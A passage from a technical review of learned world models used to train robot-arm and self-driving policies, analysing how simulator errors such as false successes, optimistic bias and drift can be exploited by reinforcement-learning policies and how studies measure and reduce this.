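The remedy was an ensemble of models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. At every simulated step, the algorithm picked one model at random to predict what happened next. It ended the round when fewer than 70% of the models still predicted an improvement. Real returns, which the paper reports only in plots, improved as the ensemble grew from 1 model to 5, 10 and 20. The improvement was more noticeable on harder tasks, such as controlling a running robot called HalfCheetah.

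Using the mean or median of the members' predictions worked less well, and HalfCheetah's performance declined again in later rounds. Choosing a member at random probably helps for the same reason as temperature in Doom, since a policy that exploits one member's errors may fail at the next step, when another member makes the prediction.

Using an ensemble would not remove an error that all its members share. But in every round the algorithm also collected new data from the true environment with the latest policy, and this data could correct shared errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble would be enough for a developer who has only a fixed set of recordings.

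### Robot arms trained in generated video

Recent work with robot arms is closer to driving, because the policy sees camera images and the simulator is a video model. The policies are vision-language-action models, networks that take images and an instruction such as "pack the phone" and output arm movements. They are first trained to imitate human demonstrations, then trained with reinforcement learning in a video world model to improve them. During this second stage, another network classifies each generated video as a success or a failure. Either network can produce a false success. The video model may show a successful grasp that would have failed on a real robot, or the classifier may label an accurate video of a failure as a success.

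*World-Env* (2025) calculates the robot arm's next position directly from the commanded movement, generates the camera image with a video model, and uses a vision-language model to supply the reward.

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) first trained its video model on robot recordings that consist mainly of successes. A model trained on few failures can't simulate them faithfully, a problem that driving developers share. *WMPO* therefore had the policy attempt the tasks and trained the video model further on the results, including the failures.

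Zhu and colleagues also generate every attempt to its end, because they think short clips make it hard to define an accurate reward and invite reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task. Full-length attempts give errors in the video more time to build up than the short rollouts in MBPO do. They also create more chances for a false success, because the judge counts an attempt as successful if any clip in it scores above a threshold. Zhu and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, to save memory and encourage new behaviour.

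Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, criticise both methods for treating the video model as a drop-in simulator without dealing with its errors. They report "spurious success signals", and in one example the generated video shows a successful grasp where the real attempt fails. During training, the success rate in the video model could keep rising while the rate in the true environment, here a hand-built robot simulator called LIBERO, lagged behind. After they retrained the video model on attempts by the improved policy, the two rates agreed better.

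This is good evidence that the policy was gaining from simulator errors, although it doesn't fully meet the definition of exploitation. The true success rate lagged but still improved during training, so the policy was also learning something useful.

Besides this retraining, Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded images taken shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, so that the video model has less to generate before reaching it. They also give the model the first frame of the attempt at every step, as a fixed reference for what is on the table. Objects drifted or disappeared in long videos when the model lacked this reference or was trained without noise added to the recent frames.

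They measured what the first two changes contribute on two sets of ten LIBERO tasks, where the starting policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts. The full method raised this to 82.5%. Without the rollouts that start near failures, it reached 79.7%. It reached 77.5% when the last 1,000 of the video model's 2,500 training attempts came from the original policy instead of the improved one. A video model trained on only the first 1,500 attempts still raised the policy's success rate to 75.8%, so simulator errors limited the gain in these tasks but did not cancel it.

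Jiang and colleagues then compared WoVR and WMPO on two real robot arms. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same two lead authors, added a two-armed robot. The table gives real success rates before and after training in the video model.

| Method | Robot and tasks | Trials per policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | Franka Panda, 3 tasks | 90 | 51.1% | 64.5% |
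| WoVR | Franka Panda, 3 tasks | 90 | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| WMPO | AgileX Piper, 3 tasks | 90 | 15.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | AgileX Piper, 3 tasks | 90 | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| WoVR+ | ARX-5, 6 tasks | 120 | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| WoVR+ | ARX-5, packing a phone | 20 | 30% | 75% |

Real success rose in every row, so any false successes did not outweigh what the policies learned. The WMPO gain on the Piper arm was only three extra successes in 90 trials, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues suspect that errors in the video model limited the gain on this arm, which has less precise sensing and control. They are comparing their own method with a competitor's, and none of the results in the table come from an independent group.

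### False successes in a long task

In the phone-packing task, which takes about 70 seconds, the robot positions a box, puts the phone in, turns the lid, passes the lid to its other gripper, and closes the box. Zhou and colleagues replayed the actions from recorded attempts in their video model and compared the results with what really happened. When the model generated the whole attempt from the beginning, it overestimated success more and more in the later stages, and objects drifted or disappeared. When it started each stage from real images, its estimates stayed much closer to the real results.

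The actions in this test were fixed, so no policy was exploiting anything. The test shows an optimistic bias that grows with the length of the generated video. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in the video model and on the real robot, across six task-policy combinations. Close agreement on overall success rates therefore doesn't rule out such a bias in a long task.

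Training on full-length generated attempts still raised real-world successes from 6 in 20 trials to 10 or 11, depending on the reward, though the increase could be chance with so few trials. Training each stage separately, from real images, raised successes to 15.

One version did worse than the policy it started from, with 4 successes in 20 attempts. Its practice also started from real images, but it practised each stage only as often as the policy reached that stage in full attempts, so the last stage got the least practice. The robot succeeded in 4 of 18 attempts at the last stage, compared with 15 of 16 when all four stages got equal practice. Both versions used the same video model and rewards, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the distribution of practice, so this fall in real performance is not evidence of exploitation.

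The way the policy explores also affects training. Reinforcement learning adds random variation to the policy's actions, and when this variation was independent at every time step, the arm jittered in ways that can degrade the video model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues instead applied the same random shift to a whole short sequence of actions. In a bottle-handling task in RoboTwin, another hand-built simulator, success from random starting positions rose from 70.7% to 91.8% with the shared shift, but only to 74.2% with independent variation. In Doom, the randomness that made errors harder to exploit was in the simulator, not the policy.

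On the same task, the researchers also kept the training method fixed and changed only the video model. The success rate was 76.6% with the older Ctrl-World model, 83.2% with a three-camera version of the WoVR model, and 91.8% with the new model. A policy trained directly in RoboTwin, with unlimited attempts, reached 94.5%. Better video models therefore led to better policies, and the best of these policies came within three points of the one trained in the true environment.

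Zhou and colleagues also mention other recent defences. HaWMPO gives less weight to rewards from rollouts that appear hallucinated, and VLA-MBPO uses short rollouts that branch from recorded states.

### From robot arms to cars

The most effective repairs in these experiments need new data from the true environment, including the policy's failures. A robot arm can miss a banana a thousand times with little harm, but a car can't collect collisions this way, and a safety driver who intervenes in time keeps the failure out of the data. Driving developers can use accident videos or staged tests with dummies, but these cover fewer situations than a policy's own mistakes would, so I expect optimistic errors to last longer in driving simulators.

 

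The robot also gets its reward only after a successful grasp appears in the video. Safe driving, by contrast, mostly means avoiding incidents, so a driving simulator can produce a false success by leaving something out. Generated video loses objects even in tabletop scenes, where the model can use a fixed first frame as a reference for what should be there. A first frame would help much less in driving, because the car's first view is out of date within seconds. Jiang and colleagues warn that changing viewpoints and longer tasks may make errors build up more.

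Other road users add a source of error that the robot tasks lack, because they react to what a car seems about to do, whereas a phone or a towel doesn't anticipate the robot's movements. The Doom monsters are the closest parallel, because the agent exploited a false link between its own movements and their behaviour. A driving policy could similarly learn that edging into a junction makes simulated traffic stop. Such an error would be harder to find than a false grasp, because researchers can put a phone back in its box and repeat an attempt, but they can't recreate the same traffic to see how the same drivers would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

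All the reward training described here gives the policy a direct incentive to reach false successes. The results are weaker evidence about the many driving systems that learn by imitation instead. Imitation can still be affected by false successes if the examples are selected by whether they succeed in the simulator. In one RoboTwin experiment, Zhou and colleagues generated 512 attempts in the video model, kept the 480 that counted as successes and trained the policy to imitate them, together with 401 successes from 500 attempts in the true environment. Success from random starting positions rose from 72.7% to 76.6%. But 94% of the generated attempts had counted as successes, compared with 80% of the true ones. False successes could explain part of that difference, in which case the policy was also imitating some failures.

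The two fields also need very different levels of reliability. A robot arm that succeeds in 80% of trials is a good result in this research, and 90 trials are enough to show a large average gain. If a policy had learned a dangerous trick that appeared once in 1,000 attempts, 90 trials would have only about a 9% chance of revealing it.

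## Measurements of errors in driving world models

Several groups have measured the errors of driving simulators directly, by giving a simulator a command or a traffic situation and comparing the result with recordings, the command itself or human judgement. These studies show where a simulator goes wrong, so one can work out which behaviour it would reward.

### Manoeuvres that human drivers avoid

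Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReSim* that world models trained only on careful human driving tend to generate a safe future even when given a dangerous command. Yan and colleagues built their Risk Foreseeing Benchmark to measure this optimistic bias. In one example, Vista receives a path that leads off the road, and the generated car doesn't follow it. In training, this error would reward careless steering, because a policy could aim at the verge or a parked car and the simulator would keep it in its lane without a penalty.

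ReSim is a video model trained on real and simulated driving. Its training clips last 4.9 seconds each. About 4 million come from online driving videos, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from the CARLA simulator. A competent driving program produced some of the CARLA clips, and an agent that picked its steering and speed at random produced the others, including dangerous ones. CARLA supplies about 2% of all the clips, but about half of those with an exact record of the car's path. The model is meant to learn what follows a bad command from the CARLA clips and what streets look like from the real videos.

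The paper's summary reports NAVSIM gains of 2% in planning and 25% in policy selection. These figures come from separate experiments and measure different things.

In the planning experiment, ReSim receives no path to follow. It generates a likely future from the front camera's recent frames and a general instruction such as "turn left". Another network infers the car's path from that video, and NAVSIM scores the path. The resulting PDMS is 86.6, compared with 84.6 for LAW, the best earlier world-model planner in the comparison. The "2%" gain is therefore two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that ReSim can generate good driving, but doesn't test whether it simulates bad driving correctly.

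The selection experiment is closer to testing exploitation. Yang and colleagues picked 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners, Transfuser and LTF, fails and the other succeeds. ReSim generates a future for each plan. A reward network, trained on CARLA videos to predict penalties for collisions and other faults, scores both futures, and the method selects the plan with the higher score.

| Selection method | PDMS on the 300 scenes |
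|---|---|
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Higher reward from Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two planners | 66.8 |
| Higher reward from ReSim, trained without CARLA | 69.7 |
| Higher reward from ReSim | 74.1 |
| Always the better plan | 94.2 |

The "25%" matches the increase from 59.2 to 74.1. This is a relative gain over selection with Vista on deliberately difficult scenes, not a 25% improvement in how a car drives.

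We can also estimate from the table how often each simulator picks the wrong plan. The two planners' scores add up to 94.9 and the better plan in each scene averages 94.2, so the worse plan averages 0.7. ReSim's score of 74.1 therefore implies that it picks the worse plan in about 21% of scenes. The rate is about 37% for Vista and would be 50% for random choice.

The comparison with Vista changes both the video model and the reward, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap is due to better video. Comparing ReSim with a version trained without CARLA is fairer, and the benefit of the CARLA clips in that comparison is 4.4 points. Since the reward network also learned from CARLA, any mistake in how CARLA handles crashes could affect both the generated future and its score.

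### Traffic that the simulator expects to control

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tests traffic models, which predict how road users move on a map and generate no images. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks these models by a realism score that combines nine measures, including speed, distance to other objects and collisions. The score is high if the real outcome was likely according to the model's simulated futures.

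In that challenge the model moves every vehicle, including the self-driving car. When developers train a policy, however, the policy moves the car and the traffic model has to respond. To test this, Schofield and colleagues ran each scene in two ways. In one, the model controlled everybody. In the other, the car replayed its recorded path and the model controlled everybody else. They then calculated two differences in realism:

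$$\Delta M = M - \hat M, \qquad \Delta M^{\text{sim}} = M^{\text{sim}} - \hat M^{\text{sim}}.$$

$M$ is the realism score when the model controls every agent, and $\hat M$ is the score when the car replays its recorded path. The versions marked "sim" exclude the car from the scoring. If $M - \hat M$ is positive, the simulation became less realistic when the model stopped controlling the car. Both this difference and its "sim" version are necessary. The replayed car is perfectly realistic by construction, so including it raises $\hat M$ and can hide problems in the traffic. Excluding it removes this advantage but can miss another vehicle crashing into it. A scene counts as a failure if either difference exceeds 0.05.

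On 4,393 recorded scenes, the model TrafficBots V1.5 had a realism score of 0.662 and failed in 16.7% of them. GUMP scored higher on realism, at 0.702, but failed in 35.6%. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.746, and failed in only 0.6%. The failure rates probably differ because of how the models were trained. TrafficBots and GUMP trained on rollouts in which they controlled all the vehicles, so they could avoid conflicts by coordinating every vehicle's movements. SMART learned to predict the next step from recorded traffic, so its training already included vehicles it did not control.

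One failure shows how this could mislead a policy. The self-driving car stops at a yellow light, as it did in the recording, and the simulated vehicle behind fails to react and hits it. When the model controls both vehicles, it sends the car through the junction without slowing down, and they don't collide. A policy penalized for collisions would learn from this not to stop at yellow lights.

The failure rate for TrafficBots rose to 24.8% when the researchers also scored the vehicles that directly influence the car's behaviour, some of which the challenge leaves out. They reduced the problem with control dropout, in which randomly chosen vehicles follow their recorded paths during training. When each vehicle had a 10% chance of being chosen, the failure rate on the standard set of vehicles fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while realism fell only from 0.662 to 0.655. But the car in these tests always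 drove as a human had driven, and nobody measured how the traffic models respond to the stranger driving of a policy in training.

### Traffic that reacts badly in video and reconstructed scenes

Some video simulators replay recorded traffic instead of predicting how traffic will move. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a real-time video model for closed-loop simulation. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) explain in *BirdDreams* that this model generates video from a layout that specifies where the other vehicles will be. If that layout comes from a recording, the vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. The simulator can then reward a policy for pulling out in front of a driver who slowed down in the recording for some other reason.

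When Seo and colleagues trained a version of OmniDreams without the other vehicles' future paths, vehicles could disappear or make implausible manoeuvres at complex junctions. A policy could then gain by entering a junction without giving way, because the crossing car might disappear before a collision.

BirdDreams generates two videos at once, a normal camera view and a simple overhead drawing of the road and vehicles. Vehicles that hide one another in the camera view are separate in the drawing, which should make their movements easier to learn. BirdDreams and a version of OmniDreams were tested with the same starting images, road map and commands, and the commands differed from what the real driver had done. Twenty-five people compared pairs of videos and judged which one showed the other vehicles behaving more realistically. They preferred BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and OmniDreams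 in 24%, and saw no difference in the rest.

The participants also marked what was wrong with the video they liked less. They marked a missing reaction to the car or to other traffic in 19% of all comparisons for OmniDreams and 11% for BirdDreams. This was the most common fault in BirdDreams, and it came up in nearly half of the comparisons that BirdDreams lost. Reactions were missing more often than these figures show, since participants did not mark faults in the preferred video. Traffic that gives way too readily had no category of its own, and it may look natural to a viewer even though a policy would benefit from it.

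In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured overreaction. They ran 288 difficult NAVSIM scenes for six seconds each, with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 planner driving the car, and compared the behaviour of 1,715 other vehicles with recordings. Their simulator and World Engine, the best earlier system in the comparison, both render reconstructed scenes and use a learned model to move the traffic.

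In World Engine, the other vehicles reacted at about the right time but too strongly. Their median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 metres per second squared, compared with 2.3 in the recordings. In RealEngine, another simulator, 73% of the vehicles' speed changes were decelerations, compared with 46% in the recordings, and the vehicles covered 27% less distance. Both errors could reward aggressive driving, such as cutting in with very little room, because the simulated driver behind brakes harder, or more often, than a real one would.

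Hu and colleagues trained their traffic model to match the recorded patterns of reaction while the planner drove from the simulated images. The share of speed changes that were decelerations fell from 66% to 50% after this training. The other vehicles still had a collision rate of 9.7%, compared with 3.5% in the recordings. A "collision" here means only that the boxes marking the vehicles overlap. The traffic model also adapted to a planner that did not change. A policy trained in this simulator would keep changing, so the traffic might become less realistic again.

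Their simulator also switches brake lights and indicators on and off to match what each vehicle is about to do. Adding these lights moved the planner's path by more than 10 centimetres in 24.3% of the scenes. A simulator with fixed lights does not train a policy to respond to them, but this is a gap in training rather than an error the policy can exploit.

### Drift over long rollouts

Drift arises because a world model usually learns to continue clean recorded frames, but in a rollout it continues its own slightly wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *HorizonDrive* (2026) describes how small errors then grow into visual artefacts, inconsistent geometry and changes in the scene's contents. It also confirms that a fixed reference frame, which helped with robot arms, works poorly in driving.

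To remedy errors in its world model, HorizonDrive runs the model on its own output and trains it to continue the resulting damaged frames with what really happened next. It then trains a faster model to imitate the corrected one over 20 consecutive steps.

HorizonDrive was tested against three other methods for reducing drift, on 150 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the public dataset nuScenes. All the methods used the same base model and training data. Image quality fell steadily during the rollout with Self-Forcing++, one of the other methods, but stayed about the same with HorizonDrive. Over the whole rollout, HorizonDrive had an FID (an image-quality score where lower is better) of 13.8, compared with 28.8 for the best of the other methods.

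HorizonDrive improved the image score by 52% but the car's path by only 9%. Its path error, which measures how far the shape of the generated path departs from that of the real one, was 3.27, compared with 3.61 for the best rival. Training over many steps did improve the path, since the same model trained on only one step at a time had a path error of 5.42.

In these rollouts, the model received the road map and the recorded positions of other road users for the entire 20 seconds, so the results don't show how long a pedestrian would stay in the video if the model had to rely on memory. The developers also let a planner steer the car in the simulator, but reported only example images from that test.

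Drift that only makes the images noisier doesn't favour any particular manoeuvre. But if obstacles fade as the rollout continues, a policy could learn to drive fastest late in each rollout, when the simulator is least reliable, because speeding up then would earn more reward.

### Comparing the command with the generated movement

Action following is how accurately the generated scene reflects the movement the policy commanded. *DriVerse* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor action following in earlier models to feeding a path or control signal directly into a video generator, whose internal features don't correspond well to such inputs.

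If a simulator turns the car only 80% as much as commanded, a policy that commands 25% more steering than a bend requires will follow the lane perfectly in the simulator. Training will favour this policy over one that steers correctly. On a real road, the favoured policy would cut the inside of the bend.

To measure this error, researchers give the generated video to a separate network that estimates how the camera moved from frame to frame. They add up these movements into a path and compare it with the path they commanded. The network's own mistakes can also make the paths differ. Seo and colleagues reduce this problem by running the same network, Depth Anything 3, on both the generated video and the real video of the same drive. They then compare the two estimated paths, so mistakes common to both tend to cancel. The HorizonDrive tests do the same with a different network, VGGT.

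Yang and colleagues used a related measure on 540 clips from a Waymo dataset that ReSim had never trained on. Real video matches its own path by definition, so its score of 0.58 roughly indicates the measurement error. ReSim scored 0.86, ReSim without the CARLA clips 1.18, and Vista 1.89. Training on the artificial crashes and random steering in the CARLA clips therefore also helped the model follow ordinary human paths.

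But the commands in this test came from human drivers, whereas a policy in training also produces commands that no sensible driver would give. To test those commands, Yang and colleagues asked people which video looked more realistic and which followed the path better, and people preferred ReSim on both questions. People comparing videos this way can't detect a steady error of a few per cent, which is enough to shape a policy's steering. comma.ai has also measured action following in the world model it uses to train openpilot.

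BirdDreams improves action following by shifting and rotating its latest overhead drawing to show how the scene would appear to move if only the car moved. It then uses the result to guide the next frames. This reduced the average distance between the generated and real paths by 35% on one dataset and 36% on another, compared with a version of OmniDreams that receives the commands directly. The measure covers only the car's own movement, so it would not detect other errors, such as a pedestrian disappearing from the scene.

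### Why image-quality scores miss these errors

The most common score in this field is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns every real and every generated frame into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}} \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \Sigma_{\text{gen}} - 2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\right).$$

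FID compares the whole collection of generated frames with a collection of real ones, rather than comparing each generated frame with the frame that should have appeared at that moment. Shuffling all the generated frames between clips would not change the score. A model that didn't respond to any steering command could therefore have an excellent FID, as long as its streets looked like real streets overall. A related score, FVD, compares collections of short clips, so it can detect jerky or unnatural motion, but it also doesn't check each clip against the one that should have appeared.

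Seo and colleagues report both FID and path error on nuScenes for six models that received recorded paths as commands. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | FID | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| BirdDreams | 14.8 | 3.42 |
| OmniDreams, with commands | 18.3 | 5.38 |
| Vista | 25.9 | 6.65 |
| GEM | 32.3 | 5.55 |
| UniFuture | 33.1 | 4.28 |
| DrivingDojo | 40.6 | 3.81 |

Among the four older models, ranking by path error gives exactly the reverse of ranking by FID. DrivingDojo has the worst images but follows the path second best of all six models. The rankings aren't reversed on the other dataset, where UniFuture is worst on both measures. Image quality and action following can improve together, as they do in BirdDreams, but one is a poor predictor of the other.

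Changing a single model can also improve FID while worsening path error. In one experiment, HorizonDrive replaced only the model that its faster model learns to imitate. FID improved from 19.2 to 14.4, but path error rose from 3.30 to 3.80.

LPIPS is stricter than FID because it compares each generated image with a particular real one. It compares neural network features instead of raw pixels, and a lower score means the images look more alike. LPIPS requires a real image of the same moment, so it can only test manoeuvres that somebody drove and filmed. It also usually averages over the whole image, so, like the training objective, it gives little weight to a distant pedestrian.

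LPIPS scores can improve when a network invents detail, even on images of single vehicles. Hu and colleagues applied two image-enhancing networks to their reconstructed scenes. Both improved LPIPS, from 0.466 to 0.415 and 0.432, but slightly worsened a separate measure of how well the image's structure matches the real one. The networks had sharpened the vehicles with details that the real vehicles didn't have.

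Vista shows what such scores leave out. It has the best FID, 6.9, of the eight earlier models in the ReSim paper's nuScenes comparison, but it missed most of the real collisions in the Wisconsin tests.

### From errors to exploitation

All these errors could reward bad driving, but none of the studies trained a driving policy in the simulator and then checked whether it had learned to exploit the errors. The policies they ran, such as Alpamayo 1.5, were not updated.

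The selection experiment with ReSim comes closest to the definition of exploitation. The simulator ranked the failing plan higher in about 26% of scenes when trained without the CARLA clips, and in about 21% when trained with them. It may therefore have ranked some failing plans higher because of an error that the added clips corrected. However, the difference is about 14 scenes out of 300, which could be ordinary variation between two training runs. Neither planner had learned from the simulator, and Yang and colleagues leave training policies inside ReSim to future work.

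## Controlled experiments that train driving policies in learned simulators

To show that a policy exploits a simulator's flaw, researchers have to train it in that simulator, test it elsewhere, and repeat the training with the flaw reduced. Two driving experiments come close to this design. One, from 2019, uses a simple model of motorway traffic, and the other is the central experiment in *AD-R1*.

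### A motorway policy with and without an uncertainty penalty

In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained driving policies in a simulator learned from video of traffic on Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 45 minutes of video, filmed from the top of a 30-storey building, showed the paths of 5,596 cars. The researchers converted the video into simple overhead images of lane markings and vehicles, then trained a network to predict the next image from the previous 20 and from the car's acceleration and steering. This network was the simulator, and the policy received the same kind of images.

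Training minimised a predicted cost, which rose when the car came close to other vehicles or overlapped a lane marking. Both the simulator and the cost are differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost of the whole rollout. The gradient leads the policy towards low predicted cost, even if the prediction is low only because of a simulator error, so the policy doesn't have to find such errors by chance.

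A second version of the training added a penalty for uncertainty. The researchers ran the simulator several times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time (a technique called dropout), and penalised actions for which the predictions disagreed. This works like the ensemble penalty in MOPO but needs only one network.

The policies were tested in recorded traffic that neither the simulator nor the policies had trained on. The other cars repeated their recorded movements. A run succeeded if the policy's car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

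| Policy | Predicted cost | Simulator's uncertainty | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| Trained with penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |
| Constant speed and direction | – | – | 87.3 m | 16.2% |
| Human drivers | – | – | 209.4 m | 100% |

The unpenalised policy had less than half the predicted cost of the penalised one, but it never completed the road. A car that held its speed and direction got almost six times as far. Henaff and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised policy "exploits errors in the forward model". They also trained each kind of policy three times in the same deterministic simulator, and the success rate was 0% without the penalty and 69.1% with it.

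*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the true environment. The two policies fit that definition if replayed traffic can stand in for the true environment. The replayed cars can't brake for the policy, which makes the test harder than real driving, but the constant-speed car had the same disadvantage. The evidence is less complete when judged by the three signs of exploitation, because predicted cost and success rate are different measures, and the penalty steers the policy away from the simulator's errors without correcting them.

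The same experiments produced a failure that would have occurred even in a perfect simulator. The cost function required more distance from other cars at higher speeds, so a policy could lower its cost by slowing down excessively. The researchers prevented this by blocking the part of the gradient that pushed the policy to slow down.

Longer rollouts greatly improved the penalised policy, even though they give simulator errors more time to build up. This is probably because an action that looks harmless at first can lead to unfamiliar situations a second later, and the penalty applies only if the rollout is long enough to reach them.

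One version of the simulator also used random variables for whatever the car's actions don't determine, such as whether the driver ahead brakes. A policy trained with random values for these variables had a success rate of 72.1%, compared with 30.8% for a policy trained with values inferred from the recorded future. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the inferred values also carried information about the recorded car's actions, making the simulator less responsive to the policy's actions.

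### How AD-R1 adds crashes to the training data

In recordings of careful driving, the car almost always moves into free space. A world model trained on them can therefore learn that the road along a commanded path will be empty because the path was commanded, when in fact the driver chose the path because the road was empty. This would explain the optimistic bias that Yan and colleagues describe. To counter it, they train the model on clips in which the path isn't free.

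Each clip starts from a safe scene in the nuScenes dataset, whose annotations identify the road, fixed objects and other road users. A program chooses a target for the car to hit. The target can be a point just outside the road, a nearby solid object, or the place where another road user will be if it keeps its current speed and direction. The car's new position after $k$ of $K$ steps is

$$p_{t+k} = (1-\gamma_k)\, p^{(k)}_{\text{inertial}} + \gamma_k\, p^{(k)}_{\text{intercept}}, \qquad \gamma_k = (k/K)^2,$$

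where the first position continues the car's previous movement and the second leads straight to the target. Over six half-second steps, the weight of the second position rises from 3% after the first step to 25% halfway and 100% at the end. The car drifts towards the target gradually, as it might if the driver were distracted.

The program then works out what the recorded future would have looked like from the car's new position. Other road users keep their recorded movements, even as the car runs into them. The model therefore learns from these clips that an obstacle stays where it is when the car heads for it, but it can't learn from them how a driver who sees the car coming would brake or swerve.

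Yan and colleagues made 1,800 such clips for training. Of these, 40% show collisions with other road users, 30% show collisions with fixed objects, and 30% show the car driving off the road or onto the pavement. Regardless of the size of the two collections, 80% of training samples come from real recordings and 20% from the synthetic clips, so a batch of 256 contains about 51 synthetic clips.

They also changed the model itself. Trajectory-aware gating draws the commanded path on a map, and a small network converts the drawing into weights between 0 and 1. The model multiplies its internal description of the scene by these weights, which should make it harder to ignore an obstacle on the path. The other change is the fidelity loss,

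$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \,\lVert \hat p^{\,t+k}_{\text{ego}} - p^{\,t+k}_{\text{ego}} \rVert^2,$$

which compares the car's position in the predicted scene, $\hat p$, with the commanded position, $p$. The weights $w_k$ set how much each time step counts. If the command sends the car into a wall and the model predicts that it swerves, the loss rises. This targets the kind of error that the Wisconsin researchers saw most often in Vista.

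### The Risk Foreseeing Benchmark

To measure optimistic bias, Yan and colleagues made another 450 clips, each with three seconds of unsafe driving. Their main measure, failure IoU or f-IoU, covers only the space $V$ around the car's future path:

$$\text{f-IoU} = \frac{|\hat O \cap O \cap V|}{|(\hat O \cup O) \cap V|}.$$

Here $O$ is the set of cubes that should be occupied and $\hat O$ the set the model predicts to be occupied. Suppose 100 cubes near the path should be occupied. A model that fills 60 cubes, 50 of them correctly, scores 50/110, or about 45%, and a model that predicts an empty road scores 0.

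The benchmark also measures overlap across the whole scene and for individual road users. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| World model | Whole scene | Around the car's path (f-IoU) | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOME | 21.01 | 14.21 | 8.75 |
| I²-World | 30.91 | 21.44 | 14.21 |
| AD-R1's model | 40.21 | 45.91 | 25.10 |

AD-R1's model builds on I²-World, so the most useful comparison is between those two. AD-R1's model has more than double the f-IoU of I²-World, and its overlap with other road users is about three quarters higher.

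None of these scores measures how often a model turns a crash into a safe outcome. They also fall when a model predicts an obstacle slightly out of place. For example, a predicted car that is shifted sideways by half its width overlaps the true one by only 33%. A score of 25.10 for other road users could therefore mean that many are slightly misplaced or that some have disappeared, and only the second error would hide a collision.

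The comparison also favours AD-R1's model because the same program generated its failure clips and the benchmark, whereas DOME and I²-World had trained only on safe driving. The improvement may be smaller for real accidents, in which people brake, swerve and lose control. The tests on real accident videos in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* are better evidence that the bias exists.

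### Training in the flawed and repaired models

The main experiment starts with DiffusionDrive, a planner that learned by imitating human drivers and scores 88.1 on NAVSIM. Yan and colleagues trained it further by reinforcement learning, using different versions of the world model to predict each plan's outcome.

| Further training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 88.1 |
| In the standard I²-World model | 85.3 |
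| With failure clips added to the model's training data | 89.1 |
| With failure clips, gating and fidelity loss | 89.3 |
| The same, with a new reward based on the predicted occupancy | 89.8 |

Training in the standard world model made the policy 2.8 points worse. After the researchers added failure clips to the world model's training data, the same kind of policy training improved the policy by a point. Neither result involves the new reward, so the 3.8-point difference should come from the change in the simulator.

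The group-standardised advantage shows how a false prediction could cause such a fall. Suppose the policy proposes 64 plans for one scene. Of these, 63 are safe and score 0.8. The last runs into a pedestrian, but she vanishes from the predicted scene, and the plan scores 1.0 because it makes more progress. The mean score is 0.803 and the standard deviation 0.0248, so the colliding plan's advantage is

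$$\hat A = \frac{1.0 - 0.803}{0.0248} \approx +7.9.$$

Each safe plan gets an advantage of about −0.13. If the simulator had predicted the collision, the colliding plan would have scored far below the others and its advantage would have been about −7.9. Because the simulator missed the collision, training pushes the policy towards the crash as strongly as it should have pushed the policy away from it.

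A larger collision penalty wouldn't strengthen the correct signal. With one bad plan and 63 equally scored ones, the bad plan's advantage is −7.9 whether the crash lowers its score by 1 point or 20. But the penalty matters if the simulator predicts some crashes and misses others. Suppose a second plan also hits the pedestrian, and the simulator correctly predicts this collision and scores it −20, the weight AD-R1 gives collisions. This widens the spread of scores so much that the falsely rewarded plan's advantage drops from +7.9 to about +0.2. In this kind of training, a simulator that misses every crash can therefore do much more harm than one that misses half of them.

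The final version of AD-R1 raised the DiffusionDrive score by 1.7 points, mostly because the planner made better progress and left the drivable area less often. The collision rate fell only slightly, from 1.8% to 1.6%. Yan and colleagues also trained a second planner, ReCogDrive, in their model, which raised its score from 86.5 after imitation to 91.9. ReCogDrive's own developers had trained a version by reinforcement learning in a simulator with two-dimensional, non-reactive traffic, and it scored 90.8.

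### Was the policy exploiting the flawed model?

Yan and colleagues blame optimistic bias for the fall in PDMS to 85.3. If they are right, the policy's score inside I²-World should have risen as its PDMS fell. They don't report that score, so readers can't check for this first sign of exploitation. The ablation also doesn't break down the 85.3, so it's unclear whether the policy had more collisions or drove worse in some other way.

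Alternatively, I²-World's rewards may have been inaccurate without consistently favouring any behaviour. A policy trained on such rewards can lose some of what it learned from human drivers without learning to exploit anything. The set-up made inaccurate rewards likely, because the world model was trained on nuScenes but the policy was trained on NAVSIM scenes, and scaling rewards within each group magnifies small errors.

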